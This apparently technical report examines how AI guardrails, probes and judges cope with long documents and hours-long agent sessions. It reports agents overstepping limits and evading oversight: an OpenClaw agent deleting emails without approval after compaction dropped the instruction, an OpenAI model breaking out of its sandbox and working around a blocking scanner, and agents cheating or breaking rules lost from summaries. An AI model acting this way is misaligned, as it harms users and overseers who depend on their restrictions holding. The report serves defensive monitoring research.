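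The pieces differ in source, since the labelled passage comes from a safety benchmark and may resemble unsafe text, while the filler comes from Wikipedia. The formula would predict a false alarm on almost every 128-piece input if each piece had a 14.2 percent chance of triggering one. But if only the labelled passage has that chance, a false-alarm rate of about 0.36 percent per filler piece is enough to produce the 45.4 percent.

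The same rough calculation for 16 pieces gives a rate of about 1.1 percent. The two calculations would give the same rate if errors were independent and equally likely in every piece. They don't, so the false alarms probably cluster in certain inputs or guardrails. Real files may also cause more false alarms than the tests measured, because the filler was pre-cleared.

When false alarms cluster, they affect fewer documents. If the insurer's guardrail reacts to surgical reports, it may raise ten false alarms on one injury claim and none on the next nine files. If a guardrail flags either every piece of a safe document or none, the document rate is no higher than the piece rate. The document rate is highest, at $Nf$, when no document contains more than one false alarm. For a piece rate of 0.1 percent, this maximum is 12.8 percent, which is close to the rate for independent false alarms.

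The alarm threshold matters more for long documents than for short text. Suppose the insurer lowers the threshold to catch veiled threats, and the false alarm rate per piece rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If errors are independent, the false alarm rate per document rises from 12 to 32 percent. To bring that down to 5 percent, the insurer would need a threshold high enough to flag only 1 safe piece in 2,500, and the guardrail would miss more of the veiled threats.

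Requiring at least two flagged pieces before flagging a document would cut the false alarm rate per document from 12 percent to less than 1 percent. But a 100-word threat usually fits inside one piece, so this rule would often let it through.

With routing, chunking raised the average false-alarm rate on the main benchmark from 16.9 to 29.4 percent, and sharpening raised it to 21.9 percent. On one set of long responses, both repairs lowered the rate, even though routing never withdraws an alarm. Unreadable outputs count as errors, so the rate probably fell because the second check produced a readable verdict where the first had not.

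### Harm that no single piece contains

Chunking also works only if at least one piece of an unsafe document is unsafe on its own. Suppose the insurer has a rule against sending contractors the health details of an identifiable person. Page 2 of a file names Daniel Reyes as the holder of claim 5180, and page 70 states that the claimant in 5180 began treatment for depression in May. A monitor that checks these pages in separate chunks can miss the violation, because neither page breaks the rule by itself.

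The first piece contains a name but no health information, and the second contains a diagnosis but no name. A perfect guardrail would pass both, yet a contractor who receives the whole file learns that Daniel Reyes has depression:

$$f_\theta(x_1)=\text{safe}, \quad f_\theta(x_2)=\text{safe}, \quad f_\theta(x_1 \oplus x_2)=\text{unsafe}$$

Here $\oplus$ means joining the texts. Overlapping pieces would help only if the two facts were close together.

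*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines the same problem among AI agents that each hold part of a dataset. One agent may know which name belongs to each user number, and another may know what each user bought. Knowing that User123 bought a blood pressure monitor reveals little until someone also learns who User123 is.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls the resulting damage a compositional privacy harm. Together, the steps move personal information out of the setting in which the person shared it, with real consequences for that person. Each step is legal by itself, so someone reviewing only one would be right to find nothing wrong, even though removing any one of them would have prevented the harm.

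The insurer could extract names, claim numbers and sensitive facts from each piece, keep them in a running record and check that record against the rule. This would catch the Reyes case if the extraction worked. It is a structural change because it adds memory to the original guardrail.

### A check that never saw the answer

Some checks have to compare two parts of a text. The insurer might want to check whether its assistant's answer about water damage agrees with the policy wording the application retrieved. A guardrail for this kind of system, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), needs the retrieved passage, the question and the answer together.

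Ronchetti audited kNNGuard, a guardrail that compares each input with 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. One part compares a language model's internal activations at the last token, and the other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Each part classifies the input by a vote among the 13 most similar examples, with closer ones counting for more. kNNGuard then uses the result from the more confident part, or a blend of both results if the two parts are about equally confident.

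The embedding part's 256-token limit cut off the answer in every RAG input over 1,000 tokens. The question and answer came after the passage, so the limit also removed them from 61 to 66 percent of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens.

Ronchetti substituted an embedding model that accepts 32,768 tokens, but the results stayed close to chance, as they had been even on short inputs that fitted within the earlier limit. The method mostly measures whether two texts are about the same subject, and such texts can still contradict each other.

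The activation part failed for a different reason. All the examples were short, and a model's activations change as its input gets longer, so the activations for a long safe text no longer closely resembled those for the short safe ones. Ronchetti tried adding longer examples, either mixed with the short ones or in a separate set for long inputs. Another adaptation read the activations every 256 tokens and averaged the two highest risk scores.

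The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages for two models with about 4 billion parameters.

| Task and input length | Part of kNNGuard | Before | Best result | Best adaptation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Harmful content, over 1,000 tokens | Activations | 0.554 | 0.828 | Separate long examples, scores every 256 tokens |
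| Harmful content, over 1,000 tokens | Both parts | 0.721 | 0.886 | Separate long examples |
| Unsupported answers, 257 to 1,000 tokens | Activations | 0.710 | 0.853 | Mixed short and long examples |
| Unsupported answers, over 1,000 tokens | Activations | 0.556 | 0.607 | Separate long examples |

Detection of harmful content largely recovered, but this test was easier than finding one threat in a claim file because the harmful subject ran through most of each long text. The first, middle and last 256 tokens all gave embedding scores above 0.8 for one model and higher scores for the other. This is also why, from the start, the truncated embedding part did fairly well on harmful content.

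Checking answers against long documents barely improved. Reading the activations every 256 tokens made it worse, because the earlier readings came before the answer appeared. At the last token, the model had compressed the entire document into one set of activations, which kept too little detail about individual facts.

If the insurer already used kNNGuard, adding longer examples would be a component change. This requires no training and adds no delay, but someone has to collect and label the examples. The insurer would still need another method for the policy-wording check.

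### Guardrails trained on long text

Another component change is to retrain an ordinary text guardrail on long examples, but there is little published evidence on how well this works. Chen and colleagues deliberately studied only repairs that need no training. AprielGuard did well on long inputs, but its own developers built the test.

Another approach is to start with a language model designed to process long documents efficiently, such as Longformer. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which introduces a family of small, fast guardrails, lists a Longformer-based classifier, Longformer-harmful-ro, that labels text as harmful or harmless. Using Longformer avoids truncation, but the classifier still has to learn to recognise one harmful paragraph among hundreds of harmless ones.

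*GLiNER Guard* also describes larger guardrails, including WildGuard and ShieldGemma, as often strong on longer inputs. But when Chen and colleagues tested those two at 32,768 words, both caught almost nothing, so deployers should ask vendors what length they mean by "long".

### Why probes lose a short passage

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being guarded. The model already produces these activations when it processes a prompt, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

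A probe gives each token $j$ a score $s_j$ and then has to combine the scores into one verdict. The simplest method is to take the mean over all $n$ tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with a learned weight $a_j$ that should be higher for important tokens:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j \qquad\qquad \text{attention} = \frac{\sum_j a_j s_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Both methods can stop detecting a harmful passage as the prompt grows. Suppose 20 consecutive harmful tokens score +6 each and every harmless token scores −1. The attention probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of a harmless one, and a positive total classifies the prompt as unsafe.

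| Method | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | +0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | +5.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Highest token score | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |

The attention probe works on much longer prompts than averaging the token scores does, but enough harmless tokens eventually outweigh the harmful ones. Using the highest token score avoids this problem, because harmless tokens cannot lower it.

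The MultiMax probe uses this idea. It has several heads, each with its own way of scoring tokens, and adds up the highest score from each head $h$:

$$\text{MultiMax} = \sum_h \max_j s_j^{(h)}$$

Taking the maximum token score raises the risk of false alarms, as combining the verdicts of many pieces does. A prompt of a million tokens has a million chances to contain a harmless token with a high score. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts.

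For further tests, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that combines averaging with taking the maximum. It calculates an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 tokens and uses the highest result. Distant harmless text cannot dilute a harmful phrase, and a single odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm because the average includes its neighbours.

The researchers also searched for designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the two chosen for comparison used maximum scores in a similar way to MultiMax.

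### What the new probes catch

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations. To test them on long inputs, they added code from public repositories to ordinary coding requests and to harmful ones. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, far longer than any input in the guardrail benchmark.

The table compares probes to a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge. The false-alarm columns cover ordinary prompts, and the last column covers attacks that another model rewrote as stories.

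| Classifier | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, multi-turn | Missed, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Selected 10-token probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
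| Final AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The mean and attention probes missed almost all the long attacks. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed 88 percent of attacks, which contradicts their statement that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts. The selected probe missed only 3 percent, although its training data included no long prompts. It missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, but this does not mean that length helps, because the two tests used different requests.

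Training on long examples also cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 88 to 1 percent. But a million tokens produce so many activations that the full dataset did not fit into the memory of Google's specialised chips, and training cost 22 times as much. The new designs got most of the benefit without that expense.

More complicated probes may bring no benefit where live traffic resembles the training data. An ordinary attention probe did as well as the AlphaEvolve designs on a set of standard classification tasks using Gemma 2 9B. A deployer that runs its own open-weight model should therefore compare the lengths of its training examples and real inputs before choosing a more complicated probe.

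Google has used these findings in probes that now run on live Gemini traffic, and it can replace one probe with another without redesigning the system around it. The insurer would have to change the structure of its system to add a probe, and it cannot do so if a provider hosts the model.

### Asking a judge about uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a prompted language model in a cascade, a design in which a cheap check passes only some cases to an expensive one. Anthropic has studied similar pairings. The cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score $p$:

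$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{safe} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the judge's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{unsafe} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The cascade in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8 percent of prompts had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. Overall error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the ranking of the best combinations could change with more data.

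The cascade sends an input to the judge only if the probe's score falls between the two thresholds, so it marks an attack that scores below the lower one as safe without using the judge. The insurer could lower that threshold to send more cases to the judge, but would then pay for more checks. Adding the second stage is a structural change, even if the insurer already has a suitable judge for other work.

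Multi-turn attacks are still difficult for all these methods to detect. In the tests, each conversation began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became openly malicious over several turns. The training data contained only 41 such attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones. The selected probe missed 26 percent of the multi-turn test attacks, and Flash, which could read the entire conversation, missed 14 percent.

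## What must a judge see when a session runs for hours?

Probes and judges already struggle with conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and an agent's session can run to hundreds of steps. Suppose a claims handler at the insurer asks the assistant to work through a backlog of 60 water damage claims, which takes most of a day. By the afternoon, the assistant's context holds the insurer's standing instructions, everything the handler has typed, hundreds of tool calls with their results, some of the model's earlier reasoning, and perhaps a summary that has replaced the record of the morning's work. Whether the next action is acceptable may depend on any of these.

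### A limit at step 3 and a breach at step 400

At step 3, the handler writes, "Don't close any claim until I've confirmed it." At step 400, the assistant closes claim 6204 without asking. A judge checks every tool call but reads only the last 50 steps. Those steps contain a policy lookup, a surveyor's report, a sensible calculation and a routine closure, so the judge lets the call through.

A window of $w$ steps that ends at step $k$ includes step $j$ only if

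$$k - j < w$$

Here $k - j$ is 397, so the judge would need a window of at least 398 steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the judge would have to read about 400,000 tokens before a single tool call. A judge that read the whole history before each of the 400 calls would process about 80 million tokens in total.

To judge step 400, the judge needs only the tool call, the handler's sentence, and any later message in which the handler confirmed claim 6204 or lifted the rule. A judge that kept only the instructions from the start would block a closure that the handler had approved at step 212. An exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the conversation that led to it, has the same problem as the 50-step judge if that conversation no longer includes step 3.

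### Long contexts also change the guarded model

A judge has more unsafe responses to catch if the model produces them more often as its context grows. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 cases, each pairing one or more documents with an instruction likely to draw out an unsafe response. The documents averaged 5,424 words. The models also received each instruction without the documents.

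| Model | Safe responses, instruction alone | Safe responses, with long document |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |

Part of the fall comes from a stricter test, which counted a case with a document as safe only if the model responded safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after. If the two results were independent, this rule alone would lower GPT-4o's rate from 73.7 to about 54 percent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 89.9 to about 81 percent. That would account for most of Claude's fall but only a small part of Llama's.

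The document's subject mattered as well as its length. GPT-4o's safety rate dropped sharply with the first 500 words of relevant text and then hardly changed, while the Llama 3.1 models kept getting worse as the text grew. Safety training on short prompts may not fix this, since a separate paper also named *LongSafety* (2024) found that mixing it with general long-context training did not make models safe on long inputs.

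Lu and colleagues tested single requests to models from 2024. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools, adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random text placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

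Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so fewer refusals did not mean more harm. Still, a deployer cannot assume that refusal rates measured on short prompts will hold in long sessions, because they can rise or fall. A small share of refusals came only after the agent had started using its tools.

### How a summary can drop a restriction

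When a session nears the limit of the context window, most agent software compacts it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The software counts the tokens in the session and acts when they reach a threshold, typically 90 to 95 percent of the window.
2. It asks a model, usually the agent's own, to summarise the work so far.
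3. It removes the old messages and continues from the summary.

For the insurer, the summary might read: "Reviewed 31 of 60 claims. Claim 6204 is ready to close. Continue with the rest." This is accurate and lets the assistant carry on, but it omits the handler's rule. A judge that reads the assistant's entire current context will not find the rule.

Salle and colleagues measured such losses on software-building tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

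These losses may not show up in the agent's performance. Starting compaction earlier or later made little difference to the task scores of the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to test. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but those files may not contain a rule about how to build it. Agents in this experiment started cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules also do not explain when the cheating began.

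In 44 real coding sessions, 81 percent of users' 269 constraints survived the first compaction after they were given. That compaction lost 6 percent of requirements for what to build, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of instructions about what not to do or touch. The handler's rule is an instruction of the last kind.

In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) tested whether losing a rule from the context changes what agents do. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as not to email anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that broke it. No model broke the rule while it remained in the context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of runs overall, with rates ranging from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for rules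 that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

Further tests on GLM-5.1 suggested that the missing rule caused the violations. The model broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when it was restored. The model also obeyed the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, but that is too short to exclude an effect of length in sessions that run for hours.

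Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. As the limit rose from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28 percent to 7 percent. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of runs with its own summaries and in 53 percent with DeepSeek's.

### The deleted inbox

A widely reported case from February 2026 fits this pattern. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had asked an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent started deleting emails without her approval. In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the same workflow had run without trouble for weeks on a smaller test inbox.

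The explanation of the cause comes from Yue herself, and reports differ on the damage. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. Yue also had doubts about her explanation, saying in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had removed every instruction to be proactive that she could find, but may have missed one. Losing the original instruction would not explain why the agent carried on after she had told it several times to stop.

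*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an agent running gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

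When the researchers repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Preserving the instruction therefore helps a lot, but the agent may still disobey it.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Some agent software already protects part of the context. According to Chen, Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages, which carry the deployer's standing instructions. In Chen's tests, rules in a preserved system message survived compaction and violations did not rise, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules were in a user's message. If the insurer's software preserves system messages, the insurer can protect its standing rules by changing a setting to put them there.

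Salle and colleagues note that Anthropic offers automatic summarisation and, separately, tools that clear old tool results and reasoning. Clearing those first frees some room and leaves the user's words in place, but a long enough session will still need a summary.

The handler's rule arrived during the session, so nobody could have put it in the system message beforehand. Wang and colleagues added a second, smaller model that reads each user message, copies any lasting restriction into a register and adds the register to every compacted context. On average, ordinary summaries kept between 1 and 12 percent of restrictions, depending on the type of session, while the register kept 90 to 95 percent. With the register, the model followed the restriction on 93 to 96 percent of test questions, up from about 54 percent, which is close to guessing because each question had two possible answers.

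Chen's version, which restores the rules word for word after every compaction, reduced violations to zero in the main test. The rules took up about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99 percent of permitted actions.

A register of the handler's rules is a structural change, but the judge can use it too. It would show the judge the handler's sentence from step 3 beside the tool call at step 400. The insurer has to record when the handler lifts a rule and accept changes only through a channel it trusts, because otherwise text that merely claims to cancel a rule could cancel it. A register cannot hold a restriction that the handler implied but never stated.

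### Four ways to brief a judge

The insurer could give the judge the full transcript, a sliding window, a running summary, or a log of actions together with the user's instructions.

| Material | What it offers at step 400 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, stored outside the agent's context | The rule and every later message | The judge may overlook the rule among 400 steps |
| Last 50 steps | Recent actions in detail | Step 3 is missing |
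| Running summary | The rule, if the summary kept it | It can lose restrictions as compaction does |
| Action log with all the user's instructions | The rule, any confirmation and the closure | The judge cannot see what the tools returned |

In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) make the best direct comparison of such choices. They collected 4,897 tool calls from agents doing security testing, where clients declare some systems off limits. Five professional testers labelled every call, and 7.7 percent were violations. Eight judges then used different amounts of material to decide whether to allow each call before it ran.

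| What the judge reads besides the proposed call | GLM-5.2, recall | GLM-5.2, precision | GLM-5.2, cost per 1,000 calls | Claude Opus 4.8, recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6, recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General rules only | 0.0% | 0.0% | $0.79 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| General rules and user's request | 78.8% | 40.3% | $1.38 | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| The same, plus earlier tool calls | 87.2% | 50.1% | $3.22 | 86.0% | 42.8% |
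| The same, plus summaries of tool results | 86.3% | 50.7% | $4.81 | 85.5% | 40.3% |
| Full transcript, including reasoning | 86.2% | 52.9% | $6.01 | 84.1% | 43.6% |

Including the user's request made by far the largest difference, because it contained the limits on the agent's actions. Without it, even a strong judge had almost nothing to compare the action with. Adding earlier tool calls helped GLM-5.2 but roughly halved Sonnet's recall, so a deployer has to test each judge with the material it will be given. Moving from the action log to the full transcript almost doubled GLM-5.2's cost but improved its F1 by less than 2 points.

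These sessions had a median of 38.5 tool calls and never exceeded a judge's context window. Caldwell and colleagues did not test a sliding window. In the request-only condition, the judge also read only the most recent user message. At step 400, the handler's most recent message might just be "carry on", so the insurer's judge needs to see all the handler's instructions.

The log-based judge would also interrupt a lot of work. GLM-5.2 flagged 13.3 percent of calls, about half of them wrongly. At that rate, a 400-call session would have about 27 false alarms, though probably fewer in ordinary claims work.

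An action log has gaps too. If the assistant puts a figure from a confidential report into an email, the judge cannot trace the figure to the report without having seen the report. Adding the tool results to the log would close this gap but could expose the judge to planted instructions. Caldwell and colleagues did not measure such attacks.

Reading only the request and the final answer takes even less compute, but it cannot reveal a fault that leaves the answer unchanged. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault did not affect the reply. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it detected nothing. When the same model checked each step, it caught every fault of these types and flagged none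 of the 100 correct runs. A deployer who tests a judge should therefore include the correct version of each faulty session.

### How judges fare as transcripts grow

More text helps a judge as long as it adds evidence. In *ObjexMT* (2025), judges had to work out the hidden aim of a conversation. Their average accuracy rose from 33 percent for transcripts under 1,500 characters to 81 percent for those over 4,000 characters, which is only about a page and a half.

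Studies of longer agent sessions mostly find the opposite. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges chose the better of two agent sessions. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. The judges often failed to penalise a violation at the end of a session when it followed many helpful steps. Comparing two sessions doubles the text a judge must read, so a judge that reads only one might stay accurate on longer sessions.

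Finding where a session went wrong is especially difficult when the session is long. On the longest quarter of sessions in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points for judging individual steps and by 11 to 22 points for locating the first error. A judge may therefore recognise a bad outcome but be unable to identify which action the handler should undo.

A sliding window can help a judge catch local errors. In *StepShield* (2026), a judge caught 58 percent of violations when it read only the current step, 62 percent when it also read the previous five steps, and 60 percent when it read the whole history. But the differences are small and the sessions had at most 20 steps, so the result doesn't justify the insurer discarding an instruction from 397 steps earlier.

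These results and the missed actions in *Classifier Context Rot*, which tested much longer records, favour giving the judge only the relevant history instead of everything. The selection must keep every instruction still in force, however old.

### OpenAI's monitor for whole sessions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company's staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then made the submission.

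In another task, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain private solutions, and the model then tried to get them through actions the scanner did not recognise. It wrote openly in its comments and reasoning trace that it was avoiding the scanner. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was no longer enough.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that checks the whole session, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and may let the work continue. OpenAI also built tests from the incidents and gave users a clearer view of long sessions. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer because it had found that its models got worse at this as sessions went on.

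To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it does not give the number of sessions, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and its improved training makes it harder to tell how much the monitor contributed. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access, but it was still tuning the safeguards to interrupt users less.

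The severity ratings also reflect OpenAI's own judgement. In one of the missed cases, a model tried, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' machines. The insurer might not call it minor if its assistant tried to open another department's files.

A deployer that checks only single calls would have to restructure its system to add a monitor like this. It would need a record of the session that survives compaction, a judge that can follow that record, and a way to pause the agent without leaving a task half done.

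### Limits that do not depend on reading everything

Some protections work the same way at step 400 as at step 4, because ordinary software enforces them when the agent calls a tool. The insurer could let the assistant prepare closures but not carry them out, or the claims system could hold each closure until the handler confirms that claim. In both cases, claim 6204 stays open even if the summary omits the rule and the judge misses the breach.

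The same approach would have suited the inbox. An agent that can read and label emails but has no permission to delete them cannot empty an inbox, whatever it remembers. If the agent needs to delete emails, the mail system could move them to a folder from which the user can restore them. If the tools already offer these options, someone only has to change a setting. Otherwise, someone has to build the approval step.

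Narrow permissions do not prevent misuse of the actions they allow. An assistant with permission to write to customers can still send a wrong decision or include someone else's medical details. Several permitted actions can also combine to produce a result that nobody would have approved. Fixed permissions work poorly when limits change with each request, as the near-zero recall of judges given only general rules suggests.

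A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but OpenAI's model found a way out of one. Caldwell and colleagues add that security testers often cannot use a sandbox because they have to work on a client's live systems, which they cannot reproduce.

Approval depends on the person paying attention. Caldwell and colleagues point to evidence that people soon accept permission requests without understanding them, as they do with security warnings. The handler may well read 60 requests to close a claim, particularly if each one shows the amount and the reason. If the assistant asks before all 400 tool calls, the handler will probably be clicking "approve" without reading long before reaching claim 6204.

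## How can so much text be inspected without making the system slow or expensive?

Suppose the insurer's assistant writes an 8,000-token reasoning trace before a 500-token answer. A guardrail that checks both has to read 17 times as much output as one that checks only the answer:

$$\frac{8{,}000 + 500}{500} = 17$$

At 10,000 requests a day, that comes to 85 million tokens instead of 5 million, not counting input. If a hosted model hides its trace, the provider has to do the extra reading.

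Checking the extra text takes computing power and can make the customer wait. Starting the check while the model is still writing shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of text to check. Using less computing power requires a less intensive check for most of the text.

### Holding text back or checking it as it arrives

Suppose the model writes 100 tokens per second, so the trace takes 80 seconds and the answer 5, and a guardrail needs 3 seconds to check the finished output. If the application holds the answer until that check is done, the customer sees the first word after 88 seconds. If the guardrail checks the text as the model writes it, it has already checked the trace when the answer begins, and the customer sees the first word after about 80 seconds. Most of the wait in both cases is reasoning time, which no guardrail can shorten.

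A streaming guardrail processes each token once, while a guardrail built for finished text must start again from the beginning each time it checks a partial output. If the second kind checked an 8,500-token output every 500 tokens without reusing earlier calculations, it would process 76,500 tokens in total, nine times the length of the output.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such guardrail, Qwen3Guard-Stream:

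1. The application sends the customer's prompt to the assistant and the guardrail at the same time. The guardrail classifies the prompt when it reaches the last token.
2. As the assistant writes, the application forwards each new token to the guardrail.
3. The guardrail labels the response so far as safe, controversial or unsafe.
4. If two tokens in a row get a label other than safe, the guardrail raises an alarm and the application can stop the response.

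The two-token rule matters because false alarms add up over thousands of tokens, as they do over the pieces of a chunked text. The tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, mark a whole text unsafe after a single alarm. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 1 token in 1,000 and its errors are independent. Over 8,500 tokens, it would almost certainly raise a false alarm, but requiring two flagged tokens in a row would cut the chance to less than 1 percent. The benefit is smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so errors tend to cluster.

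Training a streaming guardrail requires knowing where a response becomes unsafe, but most training data has only one label per response. To find that point, Qwen3Guard's developers cut each unsafe response at every token and had several language models continue it from each cut. If about 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the cut became a candidate. A judge then read only the text before the cut and decided whether it was already unsafe, because models sometimes continue a harmless beginning in a harmful way. The developers marked everything from the first confirmed token onwards as unsafe.

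### What streaming costs in accuracy and delay

The table compares F1 scores for Qwen3Guard-Stream and Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version that reads the finished text. The averages cover seven English tests and use the better of the strict and loose modes on each. The last two columns give strict-mode scores on one of those tests, which consists of output from reasoning models, including their traces.

| Model size | Average, finished text | Average, streaming | Reasoning output, finished text | Reasoning output, streaming |
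|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 82.0 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

Streaming lowers scores by two to three points on average, though the two larger models score almost the same on reasoning output. The smallest model drops further on responses in 17 languages, from 74.2 to 70.6.

These scores don't measure delay, because an alarm on the last token of an unsafe response counts as much as one on the first. The two-token rule delays every alarm by at least one token, and the guardrail may need several more words to recognise the harm. If the alarm comes 50 tokens late, the customer has already seen about 38 unsafe words. The application can prevent this by displaying text 50 tokens behind the model, which adds a half-second delay if the model generates 100 tokens per second. The application should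 be stricter with tool calls and hold each one until the guardrail has checked the whole call.

A streaming guardrail also has to evaluate traces before they are complete. If a model describes part of a dangerous method and then explains why it will refuse, the guardrail can stop the response before the model reaches the refusal.

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model and doesn't need access to the assistant's internals. The insurer would still have to build a way to send the guard model tokens as the assistant generates them and a way to stop a response partway through, which is a structural change for an application that checks only finished text.

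### Why Anthropic's classifier reads the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic made a streaming check much cheaper to run. The system blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed.

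The previous version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Testers got past it with conversations in which each part looked harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and response together. It checks the prompt first, then the response in batches of tokens as the model writes. It stores its calculations on the earlier text so that it does not have to repeat them for each batch.

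The exchange classifier needed no special training. Anthropic used its existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the response as well as the prompt. But this model was larger than the one that had previously checked responses, so the amount of computation rose by 50 percent.

### A probe first, then a classifier

To reduce the cost, Anthropic built a cascade in which a small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10 percent to a larger one. It then replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, and Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting version production-grade.

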